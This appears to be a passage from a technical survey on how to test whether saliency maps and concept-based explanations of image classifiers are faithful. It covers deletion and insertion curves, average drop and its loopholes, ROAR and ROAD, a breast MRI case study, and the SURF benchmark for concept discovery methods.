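deletion area = (1/*N*) Σₖ *p*(*k*),

which is the area under the curve of probability against the share of the image removed. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a low area is better. The insertion test starts from the reference image and restores the regions in the same order, so a high area is better.

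Suppose an image has four regions, and the network gives its class a probability of 0.9. Replacing all four regions lowers the probability to 0.1. The table shows the results for one map and for the same map with its ranking reversed.

| Test and order | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map's order | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Deletion, reversed order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
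| Insertion, map's order | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Insertion, reversed order | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.425 |

The original ranking does better on both tests. The example uses the same reference for both, but researchers usually replace deleted regions with black and insert regions into a blurred image.

These tests can detect evidence that gradients miss because of saturation. If either of two cells is enough to produce the score, the deletion curve still falls once both are removed. However, like NRA, the tests use only the order of the values, so they cannot show whether the sizes of the values are right.

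The two tests can also rank methods differently. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compared nine methods on 200 bird photographs, with each area expressed as a percentage of the confidence for the full image. B-cos ViT had the second-best deletion area (14.7) but the worst insertion area (36.9). Grad-CAM was best on deletion and SOP was best on insertion. The paper explains that both tests give better scores to maps that concentrate on the few pixels to which the model is most sensitive. A method that gives one value to a whole body part is at a disadvantage, even if the model does use that part.

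*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) also points out that a good result does not show that a map is specific to one class. Covering an animal's head may lower the probability of "zebra", but the head may be equally good evidence for "horse". A map that marks the head would do well on deletion without showing why the network predicted "zebra" rather than "horse".

### Average drop and the map that keeps everything

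Two older measures need only one extra run of the network per image. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, attributes them to Chattopadhay and colleagues, who also developed Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The researcher scales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, which darkens everything the map leaves out. If *y* is the class's probability for the full image and *o* is its probability for the masked one, then

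drop = max(0, *y* − *o*) / *y*.

Average drop is the mean of this value over many images, and lower is better. Increase in confidence, also called average increase, is the share of images where *o* is greater than *y*. If masking lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 in one image and raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 in another, the drops are 25% and 0%, so the average drop is 12.5%. The increase in confidence is 50%.

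Neither measure has a penalty for keeping too much of the image. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top left corner. It is the same for every image and every network. The researchers ran it on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with these results (in %):

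| Map | Average drop, VGG-16 | Increase, VGG-16 | Average drop, ResNet-50 | Increase, ResNet-50 | Deletion area, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop in all six networks examined and the highest increase in four. The increase is close to 50%, probably because darkening one corner pixel raises the probability about as often as it lowers it, and the measure counts any rise, however small.

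Pham writes that this experiment also showed how easily people can manipulate deletion and insertion. The deletion results suggest the opposite, since Fake-CAM did much worse than every real method. Insertion was less reliable because Fake-CAM beat three of the five real methods on VGG-16, with an insertion area of 35.70 against 19.56 for Grad-CAM.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, to close the loophole. It is the harmonic mean of three numbers, so one very low number pulls down the whole score:

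- coherency, which measures how similar the map remains when the researcher computes it again from the masked image
- one minus complexity, where complexity is the map's average brightness
- one minus the average drop.

Fake-CAM is almost entirely bright, so its ADCC is close to zero. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes another trivial map, HalfCAM, that still gets a high ADCC. HalfCAM has a value of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. The masked image is a dimmer version of the original, which the network can still recognise, and the complexity is only 0.5. If dimming reduced the confidence by 10%, the ADCC would be 3/(1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9), or about 0.73, close to the 0.75 that Grad-CAM scored on ResNet-50 in the earlier experiment. In tests with 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average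 drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

Other researchers have replaced the measures instead of combining them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues stopped reporting average drop and average increase because of a flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified in 2024. Average gain corrects this flaw. *JAFAR* (2025) defines it as a measure of how much masking raises the confidence, not just how often. A rise from 0.8 to 0.8001 therefore adds almost nothing to the score, and neither does a map that keeps the whole image. However, average gain is biased towards methods such as Opti-CAM, which Zhang and colleagues also designed. Opti-CAM chooses the channel weights for each image to maximise the class score of the masked image. That is very close to what average gain measures, so such a method should score well almost by construction.

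### When the damage comes from the blanking

All these tests run the network on images unlike any in its training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) states that the output may change for this reason, whether or not the removed region mattered. A black square could resemble a shadow or a piece of another object. If a black square anywhere in the image lowered the probability of "zebra" by 0.3, every map would seem to mark some of the evidence. Karjauv's cover had this kind of effect in the garden spider photograph.

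**Retraining.** *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which removes the same percentage of top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with pixels removed, a fall in accuracy should mean that those pixels contained useful information. ROAR worked as intended on an artificial dataset whose informative features were known. When the ranking put the uninformative features first, accuracy did not fall until all of them, 75% of the total, had been removed.

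The benchmark involved training five networks for each explanation method at each level of removal, so comparing eight methods at five levels would take 200 training runs. Because this takes so much computing time, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* used ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

Retraining also means that ROAR measures a series of new models, so, as *GANMEX* (2020) notes, it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which features one particular model uses. Suppose a network recognises zebras only by their heads, although their legs would do just as well. A correct map marks the heads. When ROAR removes the heads and retrains, the new network learns to use the legs, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map looks wrong. The 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all of a set of redundant features are removed.

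Blurring a map can also improve its ROAR score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) applied fixed transformations to finished maps without using the model or the data. These transformations cannot add information about how the model decides, but they often improved the scores. The paper traced this to a bias in ROAR towards blurry masks, which appeared in all three of its image collections. A better ROAR score therefore does not by itself show that a map is more faithful.

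**Better infilling.** *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) keeps the original network and makes the removal less noticeable. Its method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Using this infill, the paper compared how explanation methods ranked with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first, where 1 means identical rankings. Retraining therefore changed the rankings little, and ROAD avoids the extra computation.

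Domeniconi and colleagues compute a ROAD score by removing the most important 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and, separately, the least important. The score is the average difference between the probability after removing the least important pixels and the probability after removing the most important ones. For the four-region image above, the differences after removing one, two and three regions are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so the score would be 0.47. A map with no useful ranking should score about 0, and both Fake-CAM-style maps and HalfCAM scored low. But ROAD also ignores the sizes of the map's values, and Song and colleagues found the same association with blurriness, so agreement with retraining doesn't rule out a bias that both tests share.

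In a vision transformer, researchers can use attention masking instead of filling the removed patches with artificial content. Masking blocks the remaining patches from receiving information from the removed ones, so the model computes its prediction without them. This works only for transformers and only for whole patches. A network trained only on complete images may also react to missing patches, so masking reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but may not eliminate it.

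### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

The choice of removal method can determine whether a test finds anything. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The study applied seven explanation methods to 116 test scans: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and five that use the transformer's attention weights, which control how much information each image patch takes from the others.

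Patches were removed in four ways. They were replaced with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or excluded from the calculation by attention masking. The black and white replacements had intensities far outside the range in the test scans. The table gives the deletion areas for a random order and for three of the localisation methods. Gradient Attention Rollout follows attention through all the layers and weights it by the gradient of the class.

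| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was hardly better than a random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's advantage over the random order grew from 0.008 to 0.176.

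Grad-CAM's area barely changed, from 0.347 to 0.336. Nearly all of the difference came from the random order, which damaged the prediction much more when the patches turned black. Black patches would have this effect if they disrupted the network wherever they were. Someone who used only black patches could have concluded that the maps contained almost no information about the model.

Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled choice, but ordinary infilling did not always fail. With the minimum-intensity patches, Grad-CAM's advantage was 0.153, almost as large as with attention masking. The problems in this experiment seem to have come more from extreme values than from replacement itself.

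The paper concludes that rankings depend strongly on how researchers remove patches. The deletion results support a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods under all four removal strategies, and the differences between them were small. Changing the test had a clearer effect. HiResCAM did slightly worse than Grad-SAM on deletion under every strategy, but with attention masking its insertion area was clearly better (0.583 against 0.525). Gradient Attention Rollout also overtook Grad-CAM when the researchers counted only the first 30% of the removals.

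#### Maps for one class and maps for any class

Two of the seven methods use attention weights without a gradient, so they produce the same map for every class. This puts them at a disadvantage in a test that tracks the probability of one class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the other methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. They used the absolute values of the gradients in these versions so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another.

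With attention masking, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and to 0.409 for Gradient Attention Rollout. The attention weights of the last layer scored 0.407, so much of the gradient methods' apparent superiority came from information about the class. A class map should provide this information, and a doctor who asks why a scan was classified as malignant needs it. The comparison is a reason to report class-specific and class-agnostic maps separately, but it does not make them equally useful. The researchers describe the averaged versions as a simple construction, and averaging may have removed more from Grad-CAM in particular than its link to the class.

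The classifier was right in only 57% of cases. It separated malignant scans from the rest fairly well, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it detected only 53% of the malignant scans. The researchers argue that an explanation should be faithful to a weak model too. This is correct, since there are also reasons for a weak model's outputs. But they acknowledge that the ranking may differ for a stronger model. Because the study used one model, one task and 116 scans, it is much better evidence that the method of removal matters than that Grad-CAM is the best choice for medical images.

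The appearance of the maps did not predict their scores. In the example malignant scan, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed considerably. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced visibly different maps but had similar scores.

### Training an explanation on its own test

If low deletion areas and high insertion areas define a good map, a program could search for the map with the best areas. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) took a step in this direction with SYCAM, which searches for channel-weight formulas that score best on a measure the user chooses. One option is average drop, but Fake-CAM shows that a near-perfect score on that measure can mean little.

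Two methods from 2026 train a second network to produce the maps. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduces the first, Ra-NEM. Its explaining network ranks an image's pixels using the classifier's internal values. During training, the program keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the explaining network, but not the classifier, to keep the class probability high.

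The researchers tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, and scored each map by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.390 for Grad-CAM++, and was about 3,000 times faster than RISE. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE, even though Ra-NEM is trained for this score and RISE is not. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes picks the wrong area because it predicts the map in a single step, whereas many other methods examine the classifier's output for each new image.

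They also prove that maximising the insertion area gives the best set of pixels of every size, but only under an assumption called monotonicity, which requires the best set of *n* pixels to always be part of the best set of *n* + 1. This assumption can easily fail. For example, the zebra's flank might be the best single region while the head and legs together are the best pair, so no single ranking would be right for both sizes. They consider the assumption unrealistic for many models, and point out that anyone who draws a single heatmap of relative importance implicitly makes this assumption.

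The other method, AHA, comes from Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*. It replaces the sorting of regions with a smooth approximation so that a network can learn directly from the deletion and insertion areas. After training, it can also adjust its map for an individual image in a few further steps. These are some of the results for a vision transformer on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, grey and blurred references:

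| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% |
| TIS, which removes sets of patches | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| AHA with three further steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% |

With the further steps, AHA led on both measures it had been trained on. It still trailed TIS on average drop, which it had not been trained on, although it had the lowest average drop on a second transformer. Schinagl and colleagues report that AHA also had the advantage on ROAD and in a comparison with outlined objects.

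A high faithfulness score from such a method shows only that the program has found an order of removal that changes the output quickly, given the replacements used in the test. It does not show that the classifier relied on those regions in the intact image, because the program may have found the places where blanking disrupts the classifier most. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on individual pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier's architecture, so they ranked larger regions, varied the size and position of the grid and penalised isolated peaks. They still describe deletion and insertion as proxies that depend on the choice of reference.

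AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, but some of that sharpness may come from DINOv3, the separate network it uses to read the image, and not from the classifier. DINOv3 is a later version of DINOv2. Ra-NEM does not read the image separately. Replacing the classifier's weights with random ones changed Ra-NEM's maps almost completely, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between the old and new versions. This is evidence that Ra-NEM does more than outline the object, and it is more independent than another deletion result would be.

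### Removing the region of a concept

The same idea applies to concept scores. If the score for "beak" depends on the beak, covering the beak should lower it. But covering any part of the image may disturb the network, so a fall in the score is hard to interpret on its own. Yan and colleagues therefore also removed a second, matched region for comparison when they tested their bottleneck model, EA-CBM.

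For each concept in an image, the researchers cover the marked region with the average colour of the rest of the image and soften the edges. In a second version, they instead cover a non-overlapping area of the same shape elsewhere on the same object, so both versions hide about the same amount of it. If the concept's score falls much more when the marked region is covered, general damage to the image is an unlikely explanation. They divide each drop by the standard deviation of the concept's scores in the test set so that drops can be compared across concepts.

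Across the six datasets with marked regions, removing the concept's region lowered EA-CBM's score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Removing the control region lowered it by at most 0.21. Without the training objective that uses similar pairs of removals, the drops for the concept's region were only 0.10 to 0.84, while the control drops were still at most 0.21.

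The removals in training used a different infill, a mixture of blur, column averages and noise, so the model was not simply repeating an exercise it had practised. It had practised a very similar one, however, so the comparison between versions of EA-CBM is again more informative than the one with other models. These are the results for the bird photographs in CUB, alongside the localisation score (CTS) of the concept maps:

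| Region objectives in training | CTS | Images in which removing the part lowered the score more than the control did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| The two that align features and maps with the marked regions | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Paired removals only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

The second version's maps were almost perfectly placed, but its scores depended hardly more on the marked parts than the first version's did. The third version's scores depended strongly on the right parts, but its maps usually highlighted other areas. Since the four versions share an architecture and differ only in their training, this is unusually direct evidence that good localisation and dependence on a region are different properties. Each version was trained only once, but the differences are too large for that to be a serious concern.

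Removing the concept's region had a larger effect than removing the control in 78.2% to 100% of cases for EA-CBM, depending on the dataset, and in 51.3% to 92.6% of cases for three other bottleneck models. The lowest figure, for a concept embedding model on everyday objects, is close to the 50% expected if the marked region had no special importance. Yan and colleagues also divided the extra drop from removing the concept's region by the average size of the change from removing the control. On this ratio, another model, PGCM, scored higher than EA-CBM on three of the six datasets, even though its scores responded in the right direction less often.

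The control matches the removed region in size but not in content. Covering a beak may disturb the network more than covering a patch of plumage of the same shape simply because the beak is more conspicuous. The test also measures only the effect on the concept score. To find out whether the class prediction depends on that score, researchers can delete the concept inside the network.

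## Removing concepts and rebuilding the prediction from them

Researchers can delete a concept inside a network by setting its amount to zero in one layer and running the remaining layers on the result. This can reveal that a method ranks the concepts wrongly. Reconstruction instead uses a simple function, called a surrogate, to predict the network's output from the concepts alone, which can show that they leave much of the output unexplained.

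### Deleting one concept at a time

Fel and colleagues adapted the deletion and insertion tests from pixels to concepts. The method under test first expresses a layer's activations as amounts of a few concepts. The deletion test records the logit that the remaining layers compute from these amounts, then sets the amounts to zero one by one, starting with the highest-ranked concept, and records the logit after each deletion. As with pixels, a lower area under the curve is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion, which restores the concepts one by one. Suppose the last layer of a zebra classifier registers three concepts in a photograph:

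| Concept | Amount | Weight for "zebra" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Stripes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mane | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

The logit starts at 9. Deleting the concepts in order of contribution lowers it to 5, then 2, then 0, an average of 2.33. Ranking by sensitivity, which is the weight alone, puts the mane first, and deleting in that order lowers the logit to 7, then 4, then 0, an average of 3.67. The sensitivity ranking does worse because it ignores how much of each concept the image contains.

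Only the order of the contributions matters here too, so claimed contributions of 100, 3 and 2 would score the same as the true values of 4, 3 and 2. Fel and colleagues therefore also use concept μFidelity, which removes random sets of concepts of equal size and correlates the fall in the output with the sum of the claimed contributions. For pairs of concepts in this example, the true values give a correlation of 1 and the inflated ones give 0.87.

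In a layer followed only by a linear layer, the result of these tests is known in advance. Removing a concept changes the logit by exactly its weight times its amount, regardless of which other concepts have been removed. Fel and colleagues prove that ranking concepts by this product gives the best possible deletion and insertion curves and a μFidelity of 1. Gradient times amount, integrated gradients, removing one concept at a time and an adapted version of RISE all produce this ranking, so concept deletion cannot distinguish between them in that layer. It can still detect a method that ranks concepts by sensitivity instead.

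A perfect deletion curve also doesn't measure what the concepts omit. If a method keeps only the stripes of the original zebra network, its curve starts at 3 and falls to 0 in one step. The ranking is perfect, but the true logit is 4, so a quarter of it is missing.

Other researchers delete the concept from the image instead. ACE's test paints the concept's pixels grey, and the test for MCD fills them in from their surroundings. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues use a third approach in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Their method, HU-MCD, is a version of MCD that builds its concepts from automatically outlined image segments. To remove a concept, they pass a mask through the network along with the image, so that most layers exclude whatever depends only on the hidden area. On 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, removing HU-MCD's top concepts lowered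 accuracy faster than removing those of ACE or MCD. But the three methods outline different regions, so the difference may not come from their contribution scores alone.

### Fidelity and completeness

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, tested ICE by reconstruction. They turned an image's concept amounts back into activations, ran the network's own remaining layers on them and compared the result with the original output. They call the agreement between the two fidelity, and measure it in two ways:

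label fidelity = (number of images given the same class by both) / (number of images),

relative error = Σ |*y* − *ŷ*| / Σ |*y*|,

where *y* is the original logit of an image's labelled class, *ŷ* is the logit from the reconstruction, and the sums run over images. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the original logits of three images are 4, 10 and 6 and the reconstructed ones are 3, 9 and 6, the relative error is 2/20, or 0.1.

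Zhang and colleagues applied both measures to two ResNet50 classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for birds, with between 5 and 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis had the best fidelity. Non-negative factorisation came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was worst. They concluded that explanations of this kind will sometimes be wrong. Where that is unacceptable, they suggested discarding the network's final layers and using the reconstruction as the classifier. With 30 or more concepts from either of the two better methods, this would reduce accuracy by 2–5%, but the explanation would match the model exactly.

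The completeness score used in ConceptSHAP, *η*, also tests reconstruction, but it measures how much of the network's above-chance accuracy the concepts can recover. ICE rebuilds the activations with a fixed procedure, whereas Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units to find the most successful way to rebuild them.

Both accuracies in the completeness score are measured against the true labels, not the network's predictions. Suppose the network and the reconstruction each classify 80% of images correctly but make their mistakes on different images. Completeness is then 1, but the two disagree on 40% of the images, so label fidelity is 60%.

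Work on MCD and HU-MCD uses "completeness" in a second sense, to mean that the contributions add up to the logit. These methods add a residual term for everything the concepts miss, so the sum is exact even if stripes contribute only 1 to a logit of 4 and the residual contributes the other 3.

### The case against the existing tests

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that both kinds of test have made concept discovery methods look more faithful than they are. Their argument against deletion runs as follows:

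1. A deletion test is valid only if it removes the whole of one concept and leaves the others alone.
2. Setting a value to zero does not guarantee this, because zero may not be a neutral baseline.
3. Deletion can also produce images or activations unlike any that the network normally handles, and a highly nonlinear network may respond to them unpredictably.
4. The change in the output may therefore not reflect how the network uses the concept in ordinary images.

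Overlapping concepts illustrate the problem with the baseline. Take the original zebra network, with weights of 3 for stripes and 1 for grass, and an image with activations of 2 for stripes and 1 for grass. A method could describe this image as one unit of "stripes" plus one unit of "striped animal on grass", which contains one unit each of stripes and grass. Deleting "stripes" lowers the logit only from 7 to 4, because half the striping remains in "striped animal on grass". Removing all the striping would lower it to 1.

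The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from research on pixels. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that altered a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to conceal its reliance on undesirable features in natural ones. They extend the point to activations, which is reasonable for early layers. The premise is weak for the last layer, though, because a linear function responds to a change in the same way everywhere, so unfamiliar activations cannot make it behave unpredictably. The objection about overlap still applies to that layer.

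Kumar and Ahuja's argument against the reconstruction tests concerns what the surrogate is allowed to use:

1. The surrogate stands for the calculation that readers must do in their heads to get from the explanation to the prediction.
2. It should therefore be simple and should use everything the explanation displays, including each concept's importance.
3. ICE's test and ConceptSHAP's test both rebuild the activations and hand them back to the network's own layer. Neither uses the importances.
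4. A high score can therefore come from calculations that the reader never sees.

This second argument is stronger, and a small example confirms it. Suppose an explanation of the original zebra photograph reports the right concept scores, 1 for stripes and 1 for grass, but gives stripes an importance of 0.1 and grass an importance of 10. ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the scores, applies the network's true weights of 3 and 1, and gets the correct logit of 4. The explanation therefore has perfect fidelity, even though it would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the network mainly detects grass.

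Kumar and Ahuja also object that the older tests score only the predicted or labelled class. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained a scene classifier with 16 concepts, fitting some surrogates to all its class scores and others only to its predicted class. For the 20 most common scene types in their data, the average distance between the surrogate's outputs and the classifier's was 2.20 for surrogates fitted to all the scores and 23.80 for those fitted only to the predicted class. Part of this gap is inevitable, since only the first group was trained to match the scores, but it shows that a surrogate trained to predict the classifier's label can get the other scores badly wrong.

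*UFO* also tested how much faithfulness is lost by making concepts easier to read. Replacing continuous concept scores with yes-or-no labels raised the distance from 2.20 to 4.12. In a simpler task, telling indoor from outdoor scenes, further simplification did not always increase the distance. Surrogates fitted to all the scores had a distance of 0.93 with continuous scores, 6.79 with probabilities and 4.20 with yes-or-no labels, the simplest of the three.

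### SURF

Kumar and Ahuja's own test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept score by its displayed importance and adds up the results:

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ *α*ᵢₖ · *c*ᵢₖ(*j*),

where *c*ᵢₖ(*j*) is the score of class *i*'s concept *k* in grid cell *j*, and *α*ᵢₖ is the importance of that concept for the class. If the network pools the grid into a single vector, the sum over cells disappears. The surrogate has nothing to train, and it has the same form as the network's final linear layer, apart from the bias. For the misleading zebra explanation it gives 0.1 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 10.1 instead of 4, so the wrong importances now count as an error.

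SURF compares the surrogate with the network on every class, using two measures:

logit error = mean of |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ| over all images and classes,

probability error = mean over images of ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ|,

where *p* and *p̂* are the probabilities that softmax produces from the original and the reconstructed logits. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2. That is the share of the probability that would have to move to another class to make the two match.

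Kumar and Ahuja use both the logit error and the probability error because each has weaknesses. The logit error has no upper limit, and it can obscure a mistake about the predicted class among mistakes about a hundred other classes. It also penalises some harmless differences, since adding 5 to every logit raises it by 5 without changing any probability. The probability error runs from 0 to 1, but it can be low even when a surrogate gets only the predicted class right.

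### Perfect and random explanations

To compare the tests, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations with a clear order of faithfulness. They used a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The first explanation is perfect. It has one concept per class, the direction of the class's weight vector in the final layer, and the concept's importance is the length of that vector. The second keeps these directions but draws the importances at random between 0 and 1. The third also replaces the directions with random ones. A sound test should give the first a perfect score and the others progressively worse ones.

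The results are averages of ten runs. The rank correlation compares the order in which the surrogate and the network place the classes.

| Explanation | Test | Same predicted class | Rank correlation | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% | −0.02 | 0.865 |
| Perfect | ICE's | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random importances | ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% | −0.02 | 0.865 |
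| Random importances | ICE's | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 0.13 | 0.862 |
| All random | ConceptSHAP's | 97.6% | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| All random | ICE's | 3.3% | 0.00 | 0.882 |
| All random | SURF | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.883 |

ICE's test gives a perfect score to an explanation with meaningless importances because it never uses them. Published fidelity figures of this kind therefore don't measure whether a method's contribution scores are right. SURF does detect the change in importances. Its 97.5% agreement on the predicted class, alongside a rank correlation of 0.13, also shows that label agreement can reveal very little about the other classes.

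ConceptSHAP's test gave a worse score to the perfect explanation than to the random one, probably partly because of how the test was adapted. Yeh and colleagues give their small network the scores of all the concepts together, whereas in this experiment it receives one concept score at a time. Even then, a suitable mapping should exist for the perfect explanation, so the 9.0% score suggests that training failed to find it. When a test has to train a surrogate, a poor score may therefore reflect the training and not the concepts.

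The probability error should also be treated with some caution, because it depends heavily on the scale of the logits. Suppose a network gives one of 101 classes a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally among the others. Halving every logit leaves the classes in the same order but lowers that probability to about 23%, an error of 0.67. If the true importances were well above 1, replacing them with numbers between 0 and 1 would have had a similar effect. The drop in rank correlation is clearer evidence that SURF detects wrong importances, because shrinking all the logits equally would not change it.

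### Seven methods with five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven concept discovery methods on the same ResNet-50. Each method had five concepts per class except the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which had 505 concepts shared among all the classes, with five active at a time. One of these methods, CDISCO, finds directions with singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, and ranks them with gradients.

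| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same predicted class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. SURF has no threshold for faithfulness, but the random explanation's probability error of 0.883 is a useful reference point. CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO do no better than the random explanation, and even the SAE assigns about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes.

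A bad SURF score for CRAFT or ConceptSHAP means that a reader cannot calculate the prediction from the displayed numbers, though the ranking may still be right. CRAFT's surrogate agrees with the network on the predicted class for 90.6% of images, which a random explanation could not do. But CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and are not meant to be multiplied by concept scores. For the original zebra photograph they are 0.9 and 0.1, so SURF's surrogate would return a logit of 1 instead of 4, although stripes rightly come first. ConceptSHAP's importances have the same problem because they are shares of accuracy.

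For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances themselves, to values that fit the linear surrogate. Each of the five concepts can also span several directions, each with its own score and importance, so the benchmark fixes the number of concepts but not the number of values in the calculation. ConceptSHAP is instead at a disadvantage, because it found 100 concepts for the whole dataset and the benchmark kept only the five with the largest importances for each class.

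Kumar and Ahuja trace much of the error to concepts that belong to a single class. ICE, CRAFT, MCD and HU-MCD find the concepts for "zebra" using only images that the network classifies as zebras. SURF then uses those concepts to predict the zebra logit for every image, including photographs of fire engines. Someone who only wants to know which features of zebras matter may not care about the resulting error. It does matter for explaining why the network chose "zebra" over "horse", because the answer depends on the horse logit for a photograph of a zebra.

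The SAE also had the lowest probability error in two other networks, 0.226 for InceptionV3 and 0.567 for VGG11. In VGG11, however, its surrogate agreed with the network on the predicted class for only 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE, so the best method depends on which outputs a user cares about. In a network that predicts facial attributes, MCD had a lower logit error than the SAE, 2.83 against 3.16. In a network that estimates age, the SAE's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. The age network's own average error was 5.14 years.

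Adding concepts did not reliably help. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the measures. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, so users can stop adding concepts at that point. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts. This qualifies the deletion result of Grobrügge and colleagues, in which HU-MCD did better, although the two experiments used different images and measured different things.

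SURF works only for the final linear layer. In earlier layers the relationship between concepts and logits is nonlinear, so a weighted sum could fail to reproduce the logits even if every contribution were right. SURF also does not measure whether people can understand the concepts. An explanation that lists the network's own weight vectors gets a perfect score, but readers would learn nothing new from it. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a test of interpretability.

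### Deletion when the concepts are part of the model

Kumar and Ahuja leave models with built-in concepts out of their benchmark because they think merging the explanation with the model removes the need to check faithfulness. FaCT, one such model, uses the reconstruction to make its predictions, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3% compared with the same networks without the concepts.

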